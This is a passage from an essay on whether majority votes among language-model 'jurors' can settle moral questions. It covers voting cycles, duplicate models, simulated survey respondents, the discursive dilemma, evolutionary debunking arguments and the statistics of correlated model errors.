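Juror 1 wants the mother to decide and, failing that, wants the console traded. Juror 2 also wants it traded, but would sooner leave it where it is than have the mother fight over it every evening. Juror 3 thinks a gift is final and wants to leave the console where it is, but would let the mother decide before trading it, to keep it in the family. None of these rankings is unreasonable. Two jurors prefer letting the mother decide to trading the console, two prefer trading it to leaving it, and two prefer leaving it to letting the mother decide. Whichever option the panel adopts, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

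A chair who puts the options to the vote in pairs can therefore choose the winner, because the option that enters last always wins. If the trade faces the mother first, the mother wins and then loses to leaving the console. If the trade faces leaving the console first, the trade wins and then loses to the mother.

For a realist, a cycle means that at least one juror has ranked the options wrongly, and a larger panel of competent jurors should identify the best one. If there are no moral facts, no juror in the table has made a mistake and there is no best option to identify. Cycles are uncommon. If all six possible rankings are equally likely, three jurors produce a cycle one time in eighteen, and cycles seem to be rarer in real electorates. But no voting method removes the difficulty entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options meets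 five conditions that each look reasonable.

A developer can avoid cycles by allowing a model jury only two labels, such as "immoral" and "acceptable", but the developer alone then decides which verdicts the jury can reach about the uncle.

### Who gets a vote?

May's conditions don't specify who the voters are. When the voters are people, an electoral roll or a list of committee members usually does. In a jury of models, the developer chooses the voters and can easily add more.

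Suppose five models judge the trade, and three vote "immoral" and two "acceptable". The developer then adds two more versions of one of the dissenting models. They vote as it did, so the panel now finds the trade acceptable by four votes to three. A realist would hardly change her mind, since the near-copies probably reached their verdict in the same way as the original and so add little evidence. Majority rule must still count them in full, because discounting a ballot on account of who cast it would violate anonymity.

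May's theorem doesn't show what has gone wrong here. Giving everyone an equal vote is fair because each person has a separate claim to be heard. Identical twins who agree about everything get two votes because they are two people. Whether two versions of a model are two voters, or one voter who has voted twice, depends on whether each version has its own claim to be heard.

One could allow each developer a single vote. The panel that judged the uncle would then shrink from four voters to three, because two of its models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, come from OpenAI. But models from the same developer don't always agree. Yuan and colleagues also pooled four versions of Meta's Llama, and on questions of duty the versions' agreement with their pooled view ranged from 40 to 69, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. It is hard to see why models that divided should share one vote. Allowing one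 vote per distinct opinion would be worse, since every contested choice between two labels would end in a tie.

The same study gives a reason to treat jurors unequally. Yuan and colleagues added a fake model to four real ones and had it score every case 0 or 1 at random. When they averaged the scores, the fake model matched the pooled verdict more closely than any real one under all five moral theories they tested. The real models mostly gave moderate scores, so an extreme score could easily tip the average. When the researchers weighted the models by estimated reliability instead, the fake model's agreement with the pool fell by 25 to 33 points.

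Giving less weight to a model that disagrees with the others wrongs nobody if the model answers at random. But a model with an unusual but considered view of duty may lose influence in the same way. If moral questions have answers, the gain in accuracy may justify this. On the social choice reading, it gives voters less say because they disagree, which anonymity is meant to prevent.

### Jurors with nothing at stake

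Even a panel without copies needs some reason for letting models vote. People usually claim a vote because a decision affects or binds them, but nothing happens to a model if the uncle keeps the console or trades it. If votes are weighted by stakes, as in the street party, every model has a weight of zero, so the panel ties on every question and a single nephew who misses his games outweighs it, whatever its size.

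The obvious objection is that jurors in a criminal trial have no stake either, and courts dismiss those who do. But courts seat jurors to find out what happened or to bring the community's standards into the courtroom, not because they have a claim on the outcome. The first purpose requires an answer to find. The second makes a juror the representative of other people, and a model could vote on that basis only if it represented somebody.

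The uncle and his nephews could also agree to accept whatever a panel decides, and the verdict would then bind them because they gave their word. That is a good way to end a quarrel, but it gives majority rule no special merit, since they could equally have agreed to follow one model or toss a coin. The coin may even be fairer, because it gives both sides the same chance, while a model has leanings that either side could discover beforehand by testing it on similar stories.

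### Models as stand-ins for people

That leaves representation as the best hope for a vote among models. Yuan and colleagues' instruction to their jurors fits this reading, since it cast each model as a representative of many people's thoughts. They also compared the pooled verdicts with human judgments of 400 cases. The two matched 56 percent of the time for judgments based on duties and 61 percent for judgments based on total benefit, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. On cases that the human judges rated totally moral or totally immoral, the figures rose to 68 and 78 percent. The pool therefore represented people least well on the cases they found unclear, which are the cases that most need a vote.

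Other researchers have asked models to answer survey questions as particular people would. The idea became popular after Argyle and colleagues (2023) described real American survey respondents to GPT-3 and had it answer in their place. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between the simulated and real answers. Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between people's and GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios.

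A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's even if it misses changes in a scenario's meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered the meaning of 30 of those scenarios by changing a few words, or even a single letter. On a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, people gave an average rating of −2.94 to a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", and 0.48 when he did it "to shave him". GPT-4o mini's rating barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. It also rated shutting a lift door on an elderly mosquito almost as harshly as shutting it on an elderly neighbour. GPT-4o mini is a small and by now old model, and stronger ones may well detect these differences, but it was one of the four jurors in the Xbox case.

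Tests published in 2026 distinguish between matching a population and matching its members. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer 42 questions as respondents from 30 European countries. When the prompt gave only a respondent's age, sex and year of birth, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and further personal detail did not consistently improve it. The models had evidently learned something about countries, but averaging neighbouring countries' survey results estimated each country's level of opinion more accurately than any model did. The models were close to useless at predicting how one respondent's answers would differ from another's.

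Stronger models predict a person's survey answers somewhat better if they know more about the person. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated respondents on answers that the real ones gave later in a Dutch panel, which surveys the same households year after year. GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 47.8 percent of the time with no information about the person, and 53.1 percent when it had their background, a summary of their earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The overall distribution of simulated answers improved much more, as its distance from the real distribution fell from 0.53 to 0.31, where 0 means the two are the same. The simulations were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers.

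*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a similar result from Peng and colleagues (2025), who found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people and their digital twins across 164 outcomes.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, education and so on. On questions about American social attitudes, the best models only equalled the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table, and the larger models did no better on these questions than the smallest.

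The models also exaggerated how far people's group determines their opinions. Americans' political leanings explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in one model's simulated answers they explained about 67 percent. If two political camps of equal size answered a yes-or-no question that divided the country evenly, and politics explained 1.5 percent of the variation, 56 percent of one camp and 44 percent of the other would say yes. If it explained 67 percent, the figures would be 91 and 9. A vote among simulated voters might still produce the right overall winner, because the exaggerations on each side can cancel, but it would leave out most of the people who disagree with their own camp.

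How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. If it is meant to predict which way a population would vote, errors about individuals do little harm as long as they cancel out in the total. But a panel used this way has a correct answer to find, which is what the public thinks, so it should be judged by its accuracy, as an opinion poll is. In such a panel, a model that nearly copies another adds only a little evidence, and no model needs to be entitled to a vote.

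Representing people takes more than predicting their votes. A pollster who knows how you will vote isn't entitled to vote on your behalf. You might change your mind on hearing the other side, refuse to take part, or dismiss a representative who got your views wrong. The people a model imitates can do none of this if they don't know it is voting in their name. Even if a simulated public always produced the same majority as the real one, the real public would have had no say in the decision.

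Models could come closer to representing people if those people took part. Wang notes that Park and colleagues (2024) built agents from people's own interviews or survey responses. The agents matched those people's answers 82 to 86 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Someone who sits for an interview, checks how her agent votes and can overrule it has made it something like her proxy. Each person who appoints an agent then has one vote, so a developer gains no votes by adding two more versions of a model. This would take far more work than putting one question to five models, and for a decision that affects only a family, it would be easier to ask the family.

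### The discursive dilemma

A fair vote can go wrong in another way when a verdict depends on several judgments. A woman has sold the car of her father, who has dementia, and tells him it is at the garage. Three jurors consider whether her lie was permissible. They agree that it was permissible if and only if two things are true: the lie prevents serious harm, because he would otherwise drive, and lies that prevent serious harm are permissible.

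| | This lie prevents serious harm | Such lies are permissible | This lie is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Juror 2 thinks it is wrong to deceive a parent even to prevent an accident. Juror 3 thinks the old man would never have reached the street. Each juror is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, a name Pettit introduced. Anna, Ben and Carla produced the same pattern when they judged the Xbox trade.

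List, in *Collective Wisdom*, describes a case that he takes from the social theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether parliament should have two chambers. In simplified terms, the Assembly had three groups of similar size. The reactionaries wanted to destabilise the regime and thought two chambers would stabilise it, so they opposed them. The moderates wanted stability and thought two chambers would provide it, so they supported them. The radicals wanted stability but expected two chambers to undermine it, so they opposed them. Most members therefore wanted stability and most thought two chambers would bring it, but most opposed having two chambers. The Assembly voted only on whether to have two chambers, and the proposal failed.

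A panel can escape the contradiction in the daughter's case by voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion, which makes her lie permissible. With the same ballots, it can instead vote on the conclusion alone, which makes the lie impermissible.

Voting on the conclusion respects what most jurors think about the act. Two of the three think she should not have lied, and it seems high-handed to overrule them. But their reasons are incompatible, and the majority rejects each one. If she asks what she did wrong, the panel can't say that lying to prevent an accident is wrong or that there was no danger of an accident, since most of its members deny both. Voting on the premises gives her a verdict with reasons behind it, which seems to me more important when the purpose of the verdict is to criticise someone.

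Premise voting has its own drawbacks. Juror 2 can block a result she dislikes by insincerely denying that the lie prevents harm, just as the French reactionaries could have blocked a two-chamber legislature by denying that it would bring stability. Models that judge separately are unlikely to vote insincerely in this way. But List also points out that whoever chooses the premises can influence the outcome. In a model jury, the developer chooses them.

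The order of the votes matters too. If the panel first decides that this lie is impermissible and then that lies preventing serious harm are permissible, it must conclude, to be consistent, that this lie prevented no serious harm. It would then have used two moral votes to settle whether an old man would have driven, against the opinion of most jurors. Pettit describes the same dependence on order in a person who adopts a majority's view on one question and then adjusts her other beliefs to fit.

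No voting rule avoids all these problems. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more issues constrain one another, as here, no rule meets six conditions at once. The conditions include that the group's judgments are always consistent, that every member counts equally, and that the verdict on each issue depends only on the votes on that issue. They think the last condition is easier to give up than most, and premise voting gives it up. But they also prove that any rule that works for all combinations of votes and violates this condition sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting.

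Realists have a reply to the problem of contradictory majority verdicts that others lack. Dietrich and List show that if the members of a group are independent, equally able and competent on every issue, the chance of a contradiction shrinks towards zero as the group grows, because the truths they are tracking are consistent. If there is no truth about the evaluative premise, this reason to expect consistent verdicts is missing, however large the panel.

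### Models for the facts, people for the principle

The daughter's case mixes a factual question with a moral one. There is a correct answer to whether her father would otherwise have driven and had an accident, but there may be none to whether such lies are permissible. List makes the same point about the French Assembly, where one premise was normative and so, on some accounts, had no independent truth value. Realists, expressivists and error theorists can all apply the jury theorem to the factual premise, even if some of them think the evaluative premise is purely a matter of choice.

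This gives both sides a reason to prefer voting on premises. Suppose six of nine jurors accept the principle that lies preventing serious harm are permissible, and three reject it. Each juror has a 0.6 chance of being right about whether the lie prevents serious harm, independently of the others. If the panel votes only on the conclusion, the three who reject the principle vote "impermissible" whatever the facts are. The panel then finds the lie permissible only if at least five of the other six believe it prevents serious harm. The table gives the chance that the verdict follows from the facts and the principle most jurors accept.

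| | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The lie prevents serious harm | 73% | 23% |
| The lie does not prevent serious harm | 73% | 96% |

Voting on the conclusion does well in the second row only because it condemns almost every lie. If both situations are equally common, it gives the right result 60 percent of the time, no better than one juror's judgment of the facts. A larger panel condemns even more often. With the same proportions, about 40 percent of a large panel will call a harm-preventing lie permissible, so the majority will nearly always condemn it. When the panel votes on the premises, enlarging it makes its judgment of the harm more reliable and leaves the two-thirds majority for the principle unchanged.

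A realist who thinks both premises have correct answers faces a similar problem. List calculates that if jurors are right about each of two premises with probability 0.65, independently, each has only a 0.42 chance of recognising that both are true. Adding jurors then makes a vote on the conclusion less reliable and votes on the premises more reliable.

Different people can vote on each of the two premises, and List shows that this can make a group more accurate when its members specialise. If twenty people each have a 0.6 chance of being right about either premise, their majority is right about a given premise 76 percent of the time. If they split into two groups of ten, and concentrating on one premise raises each person's chance to 0.7, each group's majority is right 85 percent of the time, even with half as many votes.

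For a model jury, the natural division is for models to vote on the facts and people to vote on the principle. A juror judging whether a man with dementia is likely to drive needs competence but no stake in the answer. Developers can fairly give near-copies of a model less weight on such a question, because nobody is owed an equal say about what would have happened. But if a care home is deciding whether its staff may tell such lies, the residents and their families have a claim to vote, and they are owed the equal treatment that May's theorem assumes.

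The Xbox verdict could also have come in two parts. Judging by total benefit, the models quoted by Yuan and colleagues pointed to the nephews' probable distress and the damage to their relationship with their uncle, which is partly a forecast. Judging by duty, they objected on principle that he took the boys' property without their agreement. A panel could estimate whether boys like these usually go back to their schoolwork once a console is gone, and leave the family to decide whether an adult may take back a gift for a child's own good.

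Few questions divide this cleanly into fact and value. "Serious harm" is partly a value judgment, so two jurors could agree about everything that would have happened to the father and still disagree about whether his daughter harms him by deceiving him every morning. A developer can ask a plainer question instead, such as whether he would have tried to drive within a month, but the people with a stake would still have to decide whether that is what matters.

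Realists will object that a vote can pick the wrong principle, and on their view it can. They can treat the people's votes as fallible evidence about the principle, as they do with any other moral question. They can still use the models' votes on the facts the way everyone else does, though the models' votes may be hard to check. The daughter lied and her father never went looking for the car, so nobody will find out what he would have done.

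## Does agreement among models point to moral truth or to shared training?

Suppose nine models judge the daughter's lie about the car, and all nine call it impermissible. Nobody can look up the answer to check whether they are right. Each model may have independently worked out the same moral truth, as astronomers at separate observatories can each discover the same comet. Or common causes, such as overlapping training texts and raters with similar tastes, may have produced all nine verdicts, whether or not there was a moral truth to discover. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that shared influences can lead several models to repeat a wrong answer, which then wins the vote, though they assume these influences rather than measure them.

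### The argument from convergence

A realist can use agreement to support realism itself, as well as particular verdicts. If there were no moral facts, people who reasoned about morality independently and from different starting points should reach different conclusions. On many questions they reach the same one. This would make sense if they had all detected the same moral facts, so their agreement is some reason to believe that moral facts exist. Schamberger's argument from disagreeing legislatures uses the same reasoning in reverse.

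Language models look like a new test of this argument. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, a philosopher whose lab tests models' moral reasoning, asks whether we would learn anything about what moral concepts rest on if models trained in different ways came to represent those concepts similarly. He leaves the question open. He thinks the models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, but his lab's tests can't show that they find moral truths. The lab doesn't assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers, so it scores whether an answer is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range.

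Agreement among models supports a verdict only if the models would have been less likely to agree had the verdict been false. Suppose the chance that all nine models condemn the daughter's lie is 0.9 if the lie was wrong and 0.3 if it was not. Their unanimity triples the odds that it was wrong. If the chance is 0.9 in both cases, unanimity leaves the odds unchanged, and the same would be true with ninety-nine models.

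### Causes that would operate whatever the truth

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) makes the best-known argument that human moral agreement fits this last description. Street lists judgments that people make across times and cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that a kindness is a reason for kindness in return, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. She argues that creatures with the reverse judgments, who thought that a kindness was a reason to harm the person who did it or that they should attack their own offspring, would have left few descendants. Natural selection therefore explains why people agree on the first set of judgments. Street thinks that people inherit basic tendencies, similar to a chimpanzee's pull towards helping another that has groomed it, and that culture and reflection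 develop these into full moral beliefs.

Realists have to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral facts. Street argues that if there is no relation, relying on our moral judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. The alternative is to claim that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive, which Street finds scientifically indefensible. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune explains Street's point by noting that parents who believe they have a duty to care for their children will leave more descendants whether or not the belief is true, so its truth doesn't help explain their reproductive success. Street makes all this conditional on her evolutionary picture being roughly right.

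The same argument works with training in place of natural selection. If adults were always morally permitted to take back a gift that harms a child, but nearly everyone who wrote about the matter said otherwise, training would still produce the models we have. Their verdict would still be that the uncle was wrong to trade the Xbox, so their agreement would not be evidence that he was.

On its own, this argument proves too much. Nothing in the training procedure refers to rivers either, yet models correctly state that the Seine flows through Paris, because the people who wrote about the Seine had seen it or had relied on someone who had. A shared source can pass on truth as well as error. If nine newspapers reprint the same agency report, their agreement is exactly as trustworthy as that report. Similarly, models could agree because they share texts, and the texts could be right because the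 writers had some moral insight. The debunking argument against models therefore succeeds only if a similar argument succeeds against the writers, or if training distorted what they wrote.

### What realists can answer

Some realists defend the claim, which Street finds unscientific, that evolution gave people moral attitudes that track moral facts. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this claim are flawed and that it could be true. If it is, human writing contains some moral knowledge, and models could have learned it.

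Skarsaune concedes that the tracking claim is probably false and offers another link between evolution and moral truth. The argument starts from the premise that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Evolution made people enjoy things that helped them survive and reproduce, such as food, status and their children's welfare, and it made them value what they enjoy. If the premise is true, evolution made these things good by making them pleasant, so our judgments about them are mostly true even though detecting moral facts did not help our ancestors survive. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony and notes that the philosopher David Enoch gives a similar account that starts from the goodness of survival. If pleasure and pain do not usually matter in this way, Skarsaune adds, many of our moral beliefs are false anyway, and realists needn't be embarrassed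 to admit it.

On this account, jurors could be competent on ordinary questions about human welfare without fully tracking the truth. If a food had been painful to eat, people would have correctly judged it bad for them. But if pleasure itself had been worthless, evolution would still have taught us to value it. Agreement among nine models that pleasure is good therefore gives a doubter no reason to accept that principle. The account also offers little help with disputed cases, such as whether an uncle may take back an Xbox. Skarsaune claims only that evolution pushed us towards the truth in a core area that includes health, happiness and social standing, and allows that it may have pushed us the wrong way elsewhere.

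Other realists reply that Street's argument would refute too much, a common response set out in the course notes *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011). Evolution shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something, as well as our sense of what counts as a good reason to act. If that refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which these realists regard as "crazy talk". A debunker can answer that an ancestor who misjudged the evidence for a nearby leopard would probably have died, so selection would tend to favour good judgment about evidence, whereas Street sees no comparable penalty for being wrong about duties. But this answer uses our standards of evidence to show that those same standards are reliable, so the realist can fairly ask why we may not defend our moral standards in the same way.

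None of these replies shows that the nine models discovered moral truths independently. At best, they show that the people whose writing the models learned from were often right.

### What correlation does to a vote

Anyone can calculate how much shared causes reduce the value of a vote, whether or not Street is right about where they lead. Score a juror's vote as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. If each juror is right with probability *p*, the variance of a single vote, a measure of how much it fluctuates from case to case, is *p*(1 − *p*). The votes of *N* independent jurors add up to a total with variance *Np*(1 − *p*). If the jurors are correlated, the total also fluctuates because they tend to be right or wrong together. Each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs adds *rp*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the average correlation. It is 0 if one juror's errors have no statistical connection with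 another's, and 1 if they always err together. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{vote share})=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr).$$

As *N* grows, this approaches *rp*(1 − *p*) instead of zero, because the jurors' independent errors cancel out in a large panel but their shared errors do not.

An independent panel of *n* jurors would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent votes a correlated panel is worth:

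$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

The statistician Leslie Kish devised this formula for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. With nine jurors and *r* = 0.39, it gives 9/4.12, or about 2.2. The table shows that adding more jurors raises this number only slightly. The middle columns give the standard deviation of the vote share, its typical distance from the average, for jurors who are right 68 percent of the time.

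| Jurors | Spread if independent | Spread if *r* = 0.39 | Independent votes the correlated panel is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 points | 47 points | 1.0 |
| 3 | 27 points | 36 points | 1.7 |
| 9 | 16 points | 32 points | 2.2 |
| 99 | 5 points | 29 points | 2.5 |

No panel with this correlation can be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. This limit describes how much the vote share varies. It doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is right, because two panels with the same *p* and *r* can distribute their shared errors differently.

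### Only as good as the shared evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) illustrate such shared errors with a government that, in late 2007, asks each of its economic advisers separately whether a recession is coming. The advisers can all be wrong because they read the same misleading figures about the banks, interpret them with the same mistaken assumptions, or even have headaches from the same weather.

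This reasoning underlies the weaker jury theorem described earlier, in which a large group's reliability approaches the share of questions on which the shared circumstances favour the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann call those questions easy and the rest difficult. They also show why average competence isn't enough. Suppose half of all questions are easy and jurors are right about them 99 percent of the time, while on the difficult half they are right 49 percent of the time. A single juror is right 74 percent of the time overall. A panel of 101 is right only about 71 percent of the time and a panel of 1,001 about 63 percent, because larger panels are more likely to get the difficult questions wrong. As the panel grows further, its accuracy approaches 50 percent.

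A large majority of models against the daughter therefore shows which way their shared texts and training push them on a case like hers, but the theorem can't be used to tell whether that is towards the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish common causes that carry evidence about the answer from those that don't, and realists and debunkers disagree partly about which kind the models' training is. A memoir by someone whose children lied to her about her illness may be evidence about what such lies do to people, whereas a rater's liking for tactful answers isn't evidence about anything the daughter did.

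Correlation between voters doesn't always limit a group's accuracy. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a suitable voting rule becomes almost certain to find the right answer as the group grows, provided that the average correlation between voters shrinks towards zero. That can happen in a society where each person is influenced by only a few others, since most pairs of citizens then have little effect on each other. It can't happen if every new voter learned from the same sources as the existing ones. In that case, according to a result of Dietrich and List that Pivato reports, even a huge population is no more reliable than the few sources it relies on.

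### Nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An earlier project had collected 100 people's answers to each pair, and the study counted the most common answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives the figure of 2.2 effective votes.

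The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8 percent. By the study's calculation, independent judges with the same accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. That is higher than the roughly 87 percent that Condorcet's formula gives for nine independent jurors at the models' average accuracy of 67.5 percent, because these judges had three labels to choose from. Wrong votes can split between the two wrong labels, so four correct votes out of nine are often enough to win. If each judge's errors divide evenly between the wrong labels, the most common answer is right about 94 percent of the time. The study's own simulation, which drew each judge's votes from that judge's actual pattern of errors on easier and harder items, gave about the same figure.

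A verdict of "immoral" or "acceptable" has only two labels, so the study's two-label task, in which judges chose the more plausible of two hypotheses, is a better guide to the size of the loss. The majority was right 88.7 percent of the time, against a predicted 96.3 percent. This loss of under eight points is much smaller than the 22 points on the first task, but it still left the majority less accurate than the best single judge, which was right 91.2 percent of the time.

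On the first task, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was correct for about 90.9 percent of them. About one unanimous verdict in eleven was therefore wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the judges had voted independently. Unanimous verdicts were still much more accurate than the panel's verdicts overall, so agreement was informative, but far less so than nine independent votes would have been.

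Two findings bear on whether the models reach their judgments independently. Errors were only slightly more similar between models from the same developer than between models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, though one might expect it to make their judgments more independent.

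One weakness of the study is that it counts any departure from most people's answer as an error. All nine models were wrong by this measure on 51 items, and 36 of those were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. Some of the models' answers there may be reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity alone can't explain the correlation between the models' errors. The nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate task with fixed answers.

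### When dissent is reassuring

The formula for effective votes uses a single number for correlation, but jurors may make the same errors on one kind of case and not on another. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied this with 28 models and 174,384 votes. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Li and Hai treated each vote as the result of a hidden score, partly shared by all the models and partly specific to each, and estimated how strongly these scores were correlated.

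For openly available models from different families, the average correlation between hidden scores was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. These numbers are higher than 0.39 mainly because they describe scores, not votes. For jurors who approve half the items, a score correlation of 0.58 produces a vote correlation of 0.39. In Li and Hai's model, if each juror is right 80 percent of the time, an infinitely large panel with a score correlation of 0.58 is still wrong about 13 percent of the time. When one model answered the same question several times, the typical correlation was essentially 1, and a majority of three such answers was hardly better than a single answer.

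The averages for good and bad items are close, but the two could differ for particular pairs of models, and this can make unanimity *weaker* evidence than a divided vote. Suppose nine jurors judge whether acts are acceptable. When an act is acceptable, each juror independently recognises this 80 percent of the time. When an act is immoral, each independently misses it 10 percent of the time, except that one immoral act in ten falls into a shared blind spot and all nine call it acceptable. If the two kinds of act are equally common, a vote of seven to two for "acceptable" makes it practically certain that the act was acceptable. A vote of nine to nothing makes it only 57 percent likely, because the blind spot would produce a unanimous vote, while two dissenting votes rule it out.

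All of these results depended on an answer key. Without one, as with the legislatures, counting agreements can't show how often jurors are right or how often they are wrong together. The correlations measured on factual tasks make shared errors on moral questions more plausible, but they don't show how strong the correlation is for family quarrels.

### Agreement after discussion

Jurors who talk to each other don't judge separately, so they are not a model jury in the sense used here. Discussion is still worth examining because people often treat agreement reached through reasoning as better evidence of truth than a tally of first impressions.

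In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, on standard moral dilemmas. Each model first rated alone how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. Afterwards, each copy gave its own rating in private.

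The groups rated rule-breaking as more acceptable than the single models did. The difference came from dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, where discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80 percent. Discussion did not significantly change ratings on dilemmas about less direct harm, such as flipping a switch. All six models moved in the same direction, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three.

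Human groups make a similar shift, but this is poor evidence that discussion leads both people and machines towards a utilitarian truth, because they arrive at similar ratings for different reasons, some of them bad. According to the research that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, people in groups shift because they pay more attention to consequences. Among the models, GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so produced the best result, while groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which utilitarianism rejects.

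The experiment shows that a model's moral rating depends on the procedure as well as on the case. For a realist who thinks each dilemma has one correct rating, the single model and the group can't both be right when they differ. No study can show which is closer without an answer key. A utilitarian will think the discussion corrected a squeamish mistake, while someone who believes it is wrong to kill one person to save five will think it weakened a sound conviction. The copies brought no new information to the discussion, but it could still have been useful, since a person can also improve a judgment by thinking about it for longer. Their final agreement deserves little weight in any case, because the researchers had told them to seek it.

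### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train one model only on texts from one moral tradition and another only on texts from a tradition that had no contact with it, using no human raters for either. If overlapping training texts cause today's agreement, the two models should disagree wherever the traditions do. If they agreed on many of the questions that divide the traditions, overlapping texts couldn't be the reason.

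Such a test would remove the effects of shared culture but not of shared biology. Writers in both traditions share ancestors, so Street would expect both models to learn that parents should care for their children and that people should return favours. Agreement would be stronger evidence of moral truth where natural selection favoured the opposite view. Street mentions an inherited tendency to treat outsiders as mattering less, and Skarsaune observes that most people he knows reject it. If models trained on the two traditions agreed that strangers matter as much as relatives, neither common texts nor the obvious evolutionary pressures would explain the agreement. A debunker might propose another common cause, such as trade rewarding fair dealing with strangers, but would have to show that it operated in both traditions.

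Researchers could also change one influence at a time. They could take two copies of a model trained on the same texts and adjust one with raters who think gifts are final and the other with raters who think adults may take them back. If each copy judged the uncle as its raters would, the ratings would explain the verdicts, and agreement among today's models might mean only that developers hire like-minded raters. If both copies still condemned him, the raters' views would not explain the verdict, but the texts still could.

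Another check is to compare moral questions with factual ones that many writers are known to get wrong, such as the popular misconceptions in Li and Hai's study. If models regularly agreed on a misconception, that would show that repetition in the training texts is enough to produce agreement. If they resisted misconceptions, that would show that they don't simply count what people say. But for most misconceptions the texts also contain the correction, and on contested moral questions nobody knows which passages are the corrections.

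The pattern of votes is a weaker clue. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a panel of independent jurors should split about as often as their accuracy predicts. A panel that splits less often, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal jurors, probably shares errors. But this calculation requires the jurors' accuracy, which for moral questions would have to be estimated from the votes alone.

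Even agreement that survived all these tests would not establish realism. Societies that never met each invented pottery because they faced the same problem and clay behaves the same way everywhere. A constructivist would expect similar convergence in ethics, because people everywhere have similar needs and should often agree to similar rules. Such convergence would be a reason to think the models had found something that didn't depend on their training, but it would leave open whether it exists independently of everyone's attitudes.

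### Putting realism itself to the vote

A nine-to-nothing vote by a panel of models would not settle whether moral realism is true. The jury theorem does seem to suit this question better than the Xbox case, because realists and error theorists agree that there is a fact about whether moral facts exist and that no vote could change it.

The models would almost certainly vote the same way whether or not moral realism was true. The realists whom Street calls non-naturalists hold that moral facts don't cause anything. If so, philosophers would have written the same books had there been no moral facts, and training on those books would have produced the same models. Other realists identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about suffering, and suffering does affect what people write. But anti-realists also believe in suffering and its effects. They deny only that it makes anything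 wrong independently of anyone's attitudes, and whether they are right about that doesn't affect what people write. On either version of realism, a unanimous vote for it is equally likely whether it is true or false, so the vote isn't evidence for or against it.

A panel's vote might still show which side has written more, or which side the raters found more persuasive. A model could also help by producing a new argument for or against realism. Philosophers would have to examine the argument, and the other eight models' agreement would not make it better or worse.

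## Can jurors' competence be measured without an answer key?

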